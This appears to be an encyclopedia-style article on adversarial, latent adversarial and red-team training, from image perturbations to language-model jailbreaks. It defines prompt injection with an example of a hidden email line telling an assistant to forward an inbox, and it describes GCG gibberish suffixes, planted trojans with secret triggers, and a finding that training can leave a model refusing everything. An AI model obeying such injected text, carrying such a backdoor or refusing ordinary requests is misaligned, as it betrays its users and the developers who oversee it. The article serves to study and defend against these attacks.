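# Adversarial, latent adversarial and red-team training for robustness to unforeseen failures

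## What adversarial training is

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models more robust. Developers search for inputs on which a model fails, train the model to behave well on those inputs, and then search again. The method comes from research on image classifiers in 2013 and 2014. Companies and academic groups now also apply it to large language models, where the failure is usually a harmful answer or an unauthorised action.

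The known weakness of adversarial training is that a model may stay vulnerable to failures nobody searched for. Researchers have tried to address this by perturbing a model's internal states instead of its inputs, by training one model to attack another, and by repeatedly attacking and repairing the model. All of these approaches take their vocabulary and much of their mathematics from the work on images.

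### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model produce a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. They found such changes by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same change could also make a second network, trained on different images, misclassify the image.

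Deliberately searching for failures is useful even though most users are not attackers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the flaw. If a capable adversary tries hard to break the system and cannot, that is much better evidence that it will not fail by chance in ordinary use.

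Any claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong output (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack), such as getting a malware detector to label a malicious program as harmless. Image researchers usually limit the attacker's capabilities with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. With ε = 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, no pixel value may change by more than 8. This rule limits the largest single change (the ℓ∞ norm), but other studies limit the Euclidean length of the whole change (the ℓ2 norm). The attacker's knowledge also varies: a white-box attacker knows the model and all its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs.

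Carlini and colleagues concede that small, bounded perturbations poorly match what real attackers do. They argue that studying these perturbations is still useful because a model that fails under such narrow conditions will almost certainly fail under looser ones.

Research on language models has added some terms. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone without the authority to give them, such as a line hidden in an email that instructs an assistant to forward the whole inbox. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a particular phrase or a patch of pixels. A red team looks for failures, a blue team repairs them, and models can now fill either role.

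### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training down as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is an input from the data D, y is its correct label, and θ denotes the model's weights. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The perturbation δ must come from S, the set of changes that the budget ε allows. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss when an attacker makes the most damaging allowed change to each example.

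If training could bring this quantity close to zero, no allowed perturbation would fool the model. This guarantee covers only the set S, and it depends on finding the true maximum inside the brackets, which nobody can compute exactly for a deep network.

Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. PGD starts from a random point within the budget and moves every pixel a small fixed distance in its harmful direction. If the result falls outside the allowed region, a projection brings it back to the nearest allowed point. Then the cycle repeats:

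$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

where α is the step size and Π the projection. (The loss goes up, despite the name; the "descent" is on the negative of the loss.) For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they took 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, on pixels that run from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they trained with 7 steps of size 2 and a budget of 8.

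After the inner search, the trainer makes the outer update by holding the attacked input fixed, computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at that input, and taking an ordinary training step. Changing the weights also changes which attack is worst, so this step might not reduce the full objective. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, shows that the step does move in a direction that reduces it if the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for a real network, but the loss on attacked examples still fell steadily in the experiments.

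Mądry and colleagues also tested whether PGD gets stuck on mediocre attacks by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture does not cover attacks that don't use gradients.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has two inputs and weights (3, −4). Its score is 3 times the first input minus 4 times the second, and it outputs "positive" if the score is above zero. The point (1, 0.5), whose correct label is "positive", gets a score of 3 − 2 = 1.

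The attacker can now move each coordinate by up to ε = 0.2. Lowering the first coordinate lowers the score because its weight is positive, and raising the second lowers the score because its weight is negative. The attacked point is (0.8, 0.7), with a score of 2.4 − 2.8 = −0.4, so the label flips. This attack causes the largest possible drop in the score. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that for a linear model this drop is exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.2 × 7 = 1.4.

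With the standard logistic loss, a training step on the attacked point adds a multiple of the input to the weights, and the multiple is larger the more wrong the model is. At a score of −0.4 and a step size of 1 (large, but it makes the change easy to see), the multiple is about 0.60, so the weights move by 0.60 × (0.8, 0.7), to roughly (3.48, −3.58). An ordinary step on the original point uses a multiple of only 0.27, because the model already gets that point right.

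| | Weights | Score at (1, 0.5) | Lowest score within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (3, −4) | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| After one ordinary step | (3.27, −3.87) | 1.34 | −0.09 |
| After one adversarial step | (3.48, −3.58) | 1.69 | 0.28 |

Both steps help, but only the adversarial step makes the whole neighbourhood of the point come out positive.

The attacker needed large changes when the input had two coordinates, but an image has thousands, and the effects of many tiny changes add up. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain why an imperceptible change can have such a large effect. Their linear classifier for distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images attacked with a budget of 0.25. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits before adversarial training and 17.9% after it. Training with random noise of the same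 size left the error between 86% and 90%. The benefit therefore came from searching for harmful perturbations, since adding variety to the training data did very little by itself.

Adversarial training also needs a strong search for adversarial examples. Goodfellow's group used a single gradient step, but Mądry and colleagues found that when larger perturbations are allowed, a network can overfit to such one-step attacks and show no robustness to PGD. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their PGD-trained networks kept 89.3% accuracy on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.3% on clean CIFAR-10 images. Later work has improved on these numbers, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still list robustness to small perturbations among the field's largely unsolved "toy" problems.

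### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a list of numbers, or vector, called an embedding for each token. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers the network computes along the way for a particular input are its activations. The weights, by contrast, are the same for every input.

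Each layer of a transformer consists mainly of an attention block, which carries information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector at each position rather than replacing it. Researchers call the running sum, from the embedding to the last layer, the residual stream. The model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

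Later layers all work from the residual stream, so a change to it at one layer affects everything downstream. One can therefore split a model at any layer into two functions, one that produces activations and one that turns them into outputs. Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations at such a split.

### Why text is harder than images

Attacks are harder to search for in text than in images because a pixel's brightness can be changed slightly, while a token can only be replaced with another token. The gradient gives a direction in which to nudge the embedding of "cat", but the nudged vector matches no token in the vocabulary, so nobody could type it. To get a valid attack, the attacker has to choose whole tokens, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10^90 possible strings of 20 tokens.

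The best-known automated attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist token swaps, then runs the model on the candidates to see which work. It typically produces a gibberish suffix that the attacker appends to a harmful request. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) estimates that such attacks take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision. One to five gradient computations can be enough to attack an image, while a single text attack could take hours on several GPUs.

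Adversarial training runs a new search at every step, so the compute each search takes matters a great deal. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues measured it for R2D2, a method that trains on GCG suffixes. Each adversarial example took 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes. Perturbing the embeddings directly took only 10 of each, but the result matches no real text. One weight update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with embedding attacks, although the R2D2 batches were four times as large.

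Jain and colleagues tried a less compute-intensive substitute. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a mixture of ordinary instructions and harmful prompts written by human red-teamers, with refusals as the target answers to the harmful prompts. The attack success rate fell from 95% to 89% on plain harmful prompts, and from 96% to 95% on prompts with a GCG suffix. The model was weak by present standards and the training was short, but the result suggests that training on prompts from one source may not protect against attacks from another.

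The objective also has to change. An attack on a language model usually aims for a specific harmful reply, such as one that opens by agreeing to help. In Xhonneux and colleagues' formulation, training on the attacked prompt raises the probability of a safe reply and lowers that of the harmful one. A third term, computed on ordinary requests, preserves usefulness. R2D2's developers found that without it a model can end up refusing everything.

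There is also no natural ε for prompts. In image work, ε limits how much an input can change because the right answer depends on the input, so replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack. But a harmful answer is a failure whatever the prompt. Rando and colleagues point out that the set S therefore becomes every possible string, and that "harmful" has no formal definition to optimise against. They judged that human experts still found worse failures than automated methods did, which helps to explain the interest in training models to write attacks.

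### Counting successful attacks

Studies report their results as an attack success rate, which can mean two things. The rate per attempt is the share of attempts that work. The rate per test case is the share of goals, such as harmful requests on a list, for which at least one attempt works within a stated number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates generally count goals, even though the term suggests attempts.

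The difference can be enormous. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, work out the case of p = 1%: one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and 90 attempts succeed about 60% of the time. A defence that cut p to 0.1% would bring the figure for 90 attempts down to about 9%, but an attacker with a thousand attempts would still get through 63% of the time. (Real attackers learn from their failures and some requests are harder than others, so the formula is only a guide.)

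Chouldechova and colleagues found this mistake in a published comparison. The comparison reported 89% success for a new attack and 31% for GCG, but the new attack's result was picked from 392 responses per request, while GCG's came from one. They also sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model from Meta, 50 times each at a setting that makes its answers highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success.

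A person or a model also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues scored attacks that translate a harmful request into a less common language, such as Zulu or Hmong. The attacks had a 96.0% success rate when scored by a check for refusal phrases, but only 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read 50 of the final responses from one target model and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

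## Failures a model was not trained on

A low attack success rate is evidence only about the attacks tested, so testing a model with the attack it was trained against shows little about what a different attacker could do. Researchers have used the word "unforeseen" for everything from a new run of a familiar algorithm to a hidden behaviour planted in the model. Claims of robustness are easier to compare when it is clear how much the test differs from the training.

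### Five distances from the training attacks

Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot to refuse a list of requests about weapons and drugs, even when a GCG suffix follows the request. A test can differ from that training in five ways.

| What is new | Example for this chatbot |
|---|---|
| A sample from the same attack method | A fresh GCG run produces a suffix that did not occur in training |
| The method, with the same goal | The attacker wraps a request from the list in a role-play |
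| The goal or type of harm | The attacker uses a GCG suffix to obtain copyrighted lyrics |
| The task domain | The chatbot now manages an inbox, and an email contains instructions from a stranger |
| The kind of failure | Someone planted a trojan during training, and a secret phrase sets it off |

One test can combine several of these changes. The email, for instance, probably also involves a new method and a new goal. Each boundary also has cases that are hard to classify.

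If a developer trains an image classifier with PGD at ε = 8 and a tester runs the same algorithm at ε = 16, it makes sense to call the tester's attack a new method rather than a new sample, even though the code is identical. Training covers a set of inputs, whatever algorithm searches it, and no training run at ε = 8 could have produced the tester's images. By the same rule, a different algorithm that stays within ε = 8 only supplies new samples. The rule works less well for text. GCG could in principle output any string of tokens, including a fluent role-play, but in practice it produces gibberish, so a fluent prompt should count as a new method.

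Whether a harmful goal counts as new depends on how finely harms are divided. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours. Developers may tune their defences on 100 of them, but not on the 410 reserved for the test or on any behaviour that means the same as one of the 410. A request about cocaine does not mean the same as a request about heroin, yet training a model to refuse one helps it refuse the other. Excluding all of one of the benchmark's seven broad categories from training, such as cybercrime or copyright violations, would be a stricter test because the model would have had no training on that type of harm.

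It is hard to tell whether an input is still inside a task domain when only the type of text has changed. For example, a classifier that detects injuries in fan fiction might be given a news report about a road accident. The definition of an injury is the same, and nobody wrote the report to fool the classifier. Testers should report such cases separately, because unfamiliar writing alone could explain a failure.

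A trojan is hard to classify when it unlocks the same harmful answers as a jailbreak. Someone planted the weakness on purpose, and the model may behave well on every input that lacks the trigger. But a search for jailbreaks could still find the trigger by chance, and training would then treat it like any other adversarial prompt. The trojan's origin therefore makes it a different kind of failure. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) accordingly tests a defence on trojans and on new classes of attack as separate problems.

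### A formal definition

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, use a narrower definition that allows proofs. A threat model N maps each input x to the set N(x) of inputs that the attacker may substitute for it. They write L_N for the adversarial risk of a model f under N, the average worst-case loss that adversarial training tries to minimise.

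The developer trains against a source threat model S, and the attacker uses a target threat model T. An attack is foreseen if T lies inside S. The risk under T then cannot exceed the risk under S, because the attacker has no options that training left out. An attack is unforeseen if T contains everything in S and more. The risk under T is then at least as high as the risk under S, and the definition alone does not limit how much higher it can be.

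During training, the developer sees only the risk under S on the training examples. Two gaps separate this figure from the true risk under T, which is the risk that matters. The sample gap exists because the training set is finite, and earlier theory had already bounded it. The threat-model gap is the difference between the true risks under T and under S. It exists because the attacker has more options under T, and it would remain even with unlimited data.

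To bound the threat-model gap, Dai and colleagues split the model into a feature extractor h and a classifier g that works on the features. They define the variation of h as the largest distance an attacker can create between the features of two allowed inputs, averaged over the data:

$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)} \lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2\right]$$

The worst input in S and the worst input in T both belong to T, so on average their features differ by at most V(h,T). If the classifier's output changes at most σ times as fast as the features, and the loss at most ρ times as fast as the output, then

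$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

For example, the linear classifier with weights (3, −4) gives the point (1, 0.5) a score of 1, and this score can serve as the classifier's only feature. With a source budget of 0.2, an attacker can push the score anywhere from −0.4 to 2.4, a variation of 2.8. A target budget of 0.4 widens the range to between −1.8 and 3.8, a variation of 5.6. The worst logistic loss rises from 0.91 to 1.95, a gap of 1.04 at this point. The upper bound on the gap is 5.6 (ρ and σ are both 1 here), so it holds but is loose. Dai and colleagues concede that their bounds may predict real losses poorly.

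The developer also doesn't know T, so they cannot measure variation across it. Dai and colleagues address this for cases where an expansion function exists. This function gives an upper limit on the target variation based on the source variation, and the limit shrinks to zero as the source variation does. In the example, doubling the budget doubles the variation whatever the weights are, so training that reduces variation under the small budget also reduces it under the large one.

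If the source attack can change only the first coordinate, a classifier with weights (0, −4) has zero source variation because it ignores that coordinate. An attacker who can also change the second coordinate can still change its score. No expansion function exists in this case, and nothing the developer measures during training bounds the damage. Dai and colleagues prove this for the extreme case in which the source attack changes nothing. They also prove that a linear expansion function exists between the usual norm-based attacks for linear features that do not respond far more strongly to some directions than to others. Whether one exists for neural networks is an open question, although in 315 saved versions of image networks the target variation stayed below a straight line with a fairly gentle slope.

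The theory suggests adding the source variation to the training loss as a penalty. Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with this penalty. They tested each network on a union of attacks that included larger perturbation budgets, spatial warping and recolouring, and counted an image as correct only if the network withstood every attack on it.

| Training attack | Penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on the training attack | Accuracy on the union |
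|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 8 | no | 82.8% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8 | yes | 72.9% | 48.8% | 12.6% |
| ℓ2 | no | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.3% |
| ℓ2 | yes | 85.2% | 67.4% | 11.8% |

The largest gain was on spatial warping, where the ℓ2-trained network's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 34.4%, so robustness did transfer to an attack not used in training. But at least one of the attacks still succeeded on about seven images in eight, and accuracy on unmodified images dropped by up to ten points in these runs.

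The formal definition covers larger budgets and added methods, but it keeps the loss fixed. It therefore does not cover new types of harm, which change what counts as a loss.

### Choosing a broader threat model

A developer can also enlarge S until it contains most of what an attacker might try. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tried to train against every change to an image that a person would not notice. No formula describes that set, so they approximated it with a threat model that includes every image within an LPIPS distance ε of the original. LPIPS is the Euclidean distance between two images' activations in a neural network, after the activations at each layer are rescaled.

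Laidlaw and colleagues checked LPIPS distance against human judgement. Participants saw an original and an attacked image for one second each and judged whether they were the same. Across seven types of attack, the average LPIPS distance correlated closely with how often people noticed a difference (r = 0.94). The researchers then used the usual min-max training, with an inner search for images that raise the loss and a penalty for images more than ε from the original.

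They tested the perceptually trained network on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, against the union of five attacks it had not been trained on. It kept 32.5% accuracy, compared with 12.3% after ℓ2 training and 0.5% after ℓ∞ training. A network trained on all five attacks, with one chosen at random at each step, kept only 0.9%. The perceptually trained network's accuracy on unattacked images was 72.6%, down from 89.1% without adversarial training.

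Dai and colleagues object that the perceptual attack was stronger than the five test attacks and contained a large part of them. Laidlaw and colleagues' own measurements support this, because the perceptual attack succeeded on nearly every image where an ℓ2 or spatial attack did. By the formal definition, then, these attacks were largely foreseen. This overlap suits a defence meant to cover more attacks, but it makes the 32.5% weak evidence about attacks outside the perceptual set, such as a conspicuous patch stuck onto an image.

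The broader set was also harder to defend. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest perceptual attack cut their best ImageNet-100 network to 2.4% accuracy. The best network on CIFAR-10 kept 9.8%, and Dai and colleagues later raised this to 30.8% by adding their variation penalty.

### A suite of held-out attacks

A fair test needs attacks that the defence was not designed to handle. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) proposed a suite of six attacks in an early revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the suite in a later revision, which keeps the same title and 2019 date. The rebuilt suite has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new, and researchers have since used it to test latent adversarial training.

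Each attack has adjustable settings, such as the brightness of every snowflake in a layer of artificial snow. PGD searches over those settings, within a budget, for the combination that does the most damage. Eight attacks form the core of the test:

- Snow adds snowflakes, and Gabor covers parts of the image with a patterned noise.
- Wood overlays rings like those in timber, and Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons.
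- Glitch greys the image and shifts the colours within horizontal bars, while Pixel makes blocks of it coarser.
- Elastic warps the image, and JPEG alters its compressed form.

The attacker has full access to the model. The developer may not train on the eight core attacks, but can use the other eleven to tune a defence. The final score, UA2, is the average accuracy over the core attacks at medium strength. Kaufmann and colleagues used human viewers to check that the images kept their content at that strength.

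ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18, scored 1.6% after standard training, 10.0% after ℓ∞ training and 13.9% after ℓ2 training. Adversarial training therefore transferred to new attack methods, but very unevenly. ℓ2 training raised the score from 0.0% to 39.7% on JPEG, but only from 0.0% to 0.3% on Kaleidoscope. Clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 56.1%.

Perceptual training also did better than norm-based training on these attacks, but by less than in Laidlaw and colleagues' own tests, where it raised average accuracy on unseen attacks by about 15 points. On a 100-class version of the suite, the best norm-based training scored 22.6%, perceptual training 26.2%, and perceptual training with Dai and colleagues' penalty 29.5%. One would expect the smaller gain of 3.6 points if Laidlaw and colleagues' test attacks overlapped heavily with the training set.

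Some networks did well without adversarial training. DINOv2, an image model trained on a very large set of unlabelled images, scored about 27%. ConvNeXt-V2-large scored 19.2%, although a small ℓ∞ attack reduced its accuracy to zero. Both are much bigger than ResNet-50, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, but it shows that a network can be robust to other attacks without being robust to the standard one. Combining methods also helped. On CIFAR-10, a data-augmentation technique called PixMix scored 15.0% alone, ℓ∞ training scored 37.3%, and the two together scored 45.1%.

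### Limited coverage

Training on attacked inputs can only correct the failures that the search for attacks finds. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, using human attackers who could write anything. A language model added a sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The failure that mattered was letting an injury through.

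The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, mostly harmless. Three rounds of attack followed. Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand, GPT-3 paraphrases supplied 12,514 more, and contractors produced a final 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers added the new examples to the training data, removed an equal number of the original snippets so that a larger dataset could not explain any improvement, and trained a new classifier.

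Training on all three rounds doubled the work of finding a failure. With the tool, contractors needed 26 minutes on average instead of 13, and without it they needed 44 instead of 20. Classifiers that had trained only on the earlier rounds also took longer to break with the tool, which is transfer to a somewhat new method. The remaining failures seemed milder too. In the worst example against the original classifier, a character turns out to have lost a hand. In the worst against the final one, a character who has already died meets her father in the afterlife, which implies his death. (A single researcher rated these, ten per classifier, without knowing which classifier each came from.)

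Performance on ordinary stories hardly changed because there was little left to improve. Each classifier missed 2 or 3 of 2,447 injurious snippets, using very strict thresholds that also blocked about a quarter of harmless text.

But the final classifier still failed in serious ways. When members of the research team attacked it with the same tool, they found direct injuries that it failed to flag and that the contractors had missed, partly because the team searched differently. Most of the examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so most of these weaknesses had been there from the start and had not been found in three rounds of attack. The classifier had only 304 million parameters, and Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger model to make fewer mistakes but not to change the basic situation.

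### Shortcuts

Even when a search finds a failure, training on it may teach the model a shortcut, a feature that sorts the training examples correctly but has little to do with why the right answer is right. For example, a chatbot trained on GCG suffixes could learn to refuse any request that ends in gibberish. It would then resist new GCG suffixes but still comply with a harmful request framed as role-play, and it would refuse a harmless question that happened to end in stray characters.

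*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports a failure of this sort in an experiment on the board game Go. The game was chosen because it should favour the defender. Go programs play far better than people on average, the game is adversarial by nature, and playing well against ordinary opponents does not inherently conflict with playing well against attackers. Yet earlier researchers had trained an adversary that could reliably beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs.

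The study tried three defences, and the defended program withstood the original attack. The adversary then continued training against the defended program and won again with a slight variant of its old strategy, using 8% of the computation that had gone into the defence. The new attack differed from the original barely more than a new sample of the original attack would have. A program would lose in this way if it had learned to recognise the original attack without correcting the misjudgement behind it, though the games alone cannot prove that this happened.

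Image classifiers are known to take the shortcut of relying on texture more than shape. Kang and colleagues tested a network trained on images whose textures had been scrambled to discourage this. Its average score against the six unforeseen attacks in their suite rose only from 13.2 to 14.6, which suggests that removing one known shortcut leaves many other weaknesses. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image changes, raised the score to 23.2.

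### Overfitting to the attack

Stronger training against one attack can make a model worse against others. Kang and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet-100 with ℓ∞ attacks of increasing size, then scored each network against ℓ∞ attacks and their six held-out attacks. A score of 100 means the network did as well as the best network trained directly on the attack being tested.

| ℓ∞ training budget | Clean accuracy | Score on ℓ∞ attacks | Mean score on six held-out attacks |
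|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Both scores rise up to a budget of 4. Beyond that, the networks become more robust to the attack they train on and less robust to the others. A developer who measured only ℓ∞ robustness would have chosen the network with a budget of 16 and lost almost five points on the held-out attacks. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* also reports cases in which a robustness technique made models less robust to new failures.

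In the same table, every adversarially trained network beat the untrained one on attacks it was not trained on. Training on ℓ2 attacks worked better still, raising the held-out score from 14.0 to 50.7. The gains extended to warping, snow and patterned noise, which look nothing like an ℓ2 perturbation. Artificial fog was the only attack on which scores did not improve substantially. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together took twice the computation and reached 50.9, so adding a second, similar attack made almost no difference.

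### Transfer in language models

Jain and colleagues trained on a fixed set of harmful prompts, with little success. R2D2, introduced in *HarmBench*, instead trains language models on suffixes generated during training by GCG, a strong automated attack. *HarmBench* reports that R2D2 gave the best robustness to GCG at the time and greatly improved robustness to a wide range of other attacks.

Success against GCG shows that the model can handle new samples, and new goals to the extent that the test requests differ from those in training. Success against other attacks shows that it can also handle new attack methods. This transfer had limits, since no defence worked uniformly well in a comparison of 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences.

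The comparison also found no relation between robustness and model size. Other evidence on scale is mixed. Kaufmann and colleagues found that larger versions of one image model did better on unforeseen attacks, scoring 9.8%, 14.9% and 19.1% at about 29, 89 and 198 million parameters. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reviews earlier work in which larger language models resisted word-substitution attacks somewhat better but were more prone to some other problems. It also cites a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues, which suggests that a model becomes more robust when it uses more computation on each answer.

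*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* argues that tests on a handful of model sizes with a fixed amount of computation cannot settle whether scale improves robustness. The defender can use more computation for a larger model or more adversarial training, and the attacker can use more for a longer search. A larger model might resist a fixed attack better and still be worse off if the computation needed to attack falls faster than the computation needed to defend. The Go result is an example of this imbalance, since the attacker needed about a twelfth of the defender's computation.

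A more recent experiment found almost no transfer, though in a much narrower setting. *Mind the Gap* (2026) studies organisations whose members vote on proposals that then run as code. An attacker can describe a proposal as harmless while the code does something else, and a language-model guard checks whether the two match. In three independent trials, a red team attacked the guard and a blue team added rules learned from the failures. The rules helped only marginally against the attacks that had prompted them, and on held-out proposals the guard did as well or better without them. The guard's original design, which requires specific evidence that the description matches the code, mattered far more. Without this requirement, the system caught 82.4% of deceptive proposals instead of 98.3%.

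## How latent adversarial training works

Latent adversarial training (LAT) keeps the min-max scheme of ordinary adversarial training but changes the model's activations instead of its input. A search algorithm looks for a small change at some internal layer that makes the output go wrong, and the developer trains the model to give the right output despite that change. The hope is that failures nobody can find by trying inputs will be easier to trigger by changing activations.

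### One change to the objective

Splitting a network at some layer gives a feature extractor f, which turns an input x into activations f(x), and a remainder g, which turns those activations into an output. In this notation, ordinary adversarial training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i+\delta_i)),\,y_i\big),$$

and latent adversarial training solves

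$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The only difference is that δ comes after f instead of before it. For text, this removes the main obstacle to a fast search, because activations, unlike tokens, can change by tiny amounts.

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* aims to make models withstand trojans, new attacks and other surprises that arrive through the input. Its threat model explicitly excludes attackers who can edit activations once the model is in use. Someone with that access could achieve much the same by fine-tuning the model. The budget ε, which in image work describes what an attacker may do, is therefore only a training setting in LAT, and the developer has to judge it by its effect on other tests.

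Latent adversarial training goes back at least to 2018, when Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues perturbed the hidden layers of ImageNet-scale image classifiers. They and others used it to make models more robust to standard norm-bounded attacks, with little compute and less loss of accuracy on clean images. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* applied it to failures the developer has not identified, and to language models of up to 7 billion parameters.

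### One training step

For each batch of examples, the trainer does the following:

1. Run the inputs through f and store the activations.
2. Search for the most damaging perturbation δ within the budget by several steps of projected gradient descent, running only g on the perturbed activations at each step.
3. Hold the final δ fixed, finish the forward pass from the perturbed activations, and compute the loss.
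4. Update the weights of both f and g to reduce that loss, then discard δ.

After training, the model runs without any perturbation.

Suppose that in a very small network, f turns a single number x into two activations, x and 0.5x, and g scores them with the weights (3, −4) from the earlier example. The score is 3x − 2x = x, and a score above zero means "positive". At x = 1, the activations are (1, 0.5) and the score is 1. An attacker who can move the input by 0.3 can lower the score only to 0.7.

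Now suppose the attacker can change the activations directly, by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.3. The most damaging change is in the direction opposite to the weights, and it moves the activations to (0.82, 0.74). The score becomes 2.46 − 2.96 = −0.5, so the label flips. No input could have produced these activations, because every input makes the second activation half of the first.

With the logistic loss and a step size of 0.1, the update changes the weights of g to (3.05, −3.95) and those of f from (1, 0.5) to (1.19, 0.25).

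| | Activations at x = 1 | Score | Lowest score within the latent budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | (1, 0.5) | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| After the step | (1.19, 0.25) | 2.63 | 1.13 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from f, whose new weights place the activations further from g's decision boundary. Training against a perturbation at one layer therefore also changes the layers before it.

### Layer, norm, budget and steps

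The developer first has to choose where to split the network. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* tried a range of layers and kept those that gave good results on both clean and adversarial data.

| Task | Model | Where δ enters |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | ResNet-50 | After the last convolutional block |
| Detecting injuries in text | DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classifier with 24 layers | Layer 3 |
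| Generating text | Llama 2 7B Chat, with 32 layers | Layer 4 |

In ResNet-50, only an averaging step and one linear layer come after the split, so g is almost as simple as in the small example. In the language models, most of the network comes after the split. The researchers also tried perturbing the vectors that the attention blocks compute, but perturbing the residual stream directly consistently worked best.

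In the published comparison of layers for the injury classifier, each layer's score depends partly on human-written attacks, the same kind of data treated as unseen in the main experiment. The choice of layer 3 may therefore have relied on information that a developer wouldn't have when facing truly unforeseen attacks. Most other early layers also did fairly well, which limits the problem.

All the pixels in an image share one scale, but one neuron's activation may vary a hundred times as much as another's. The researchers therefore compared a plain limit on the norm of δ with a normalised one, which multiplies each component by that neuron's standard deviation in the batch, so that activations that naturally vary more can change more. They found no clear difference between the two.

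Choosing ε is harder. In the small network, doubling the weights of f would double the activations and raise the lowest score from −0.5 to 0.5, but the network would classify every input as before. A model could in principle pass the latent test this way without becoming more robust. Tying ε to the size of the activations guards against this. The comparison of layers set ε to a fixed proportion of the activations' norm in each batch. For the main experiments, the researchers trained with several values of ε and evaluated several checkpoints from each run to examine the range of trade-offs between clean and robust performance. They concede that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret and that they know of no principled way to choose it.

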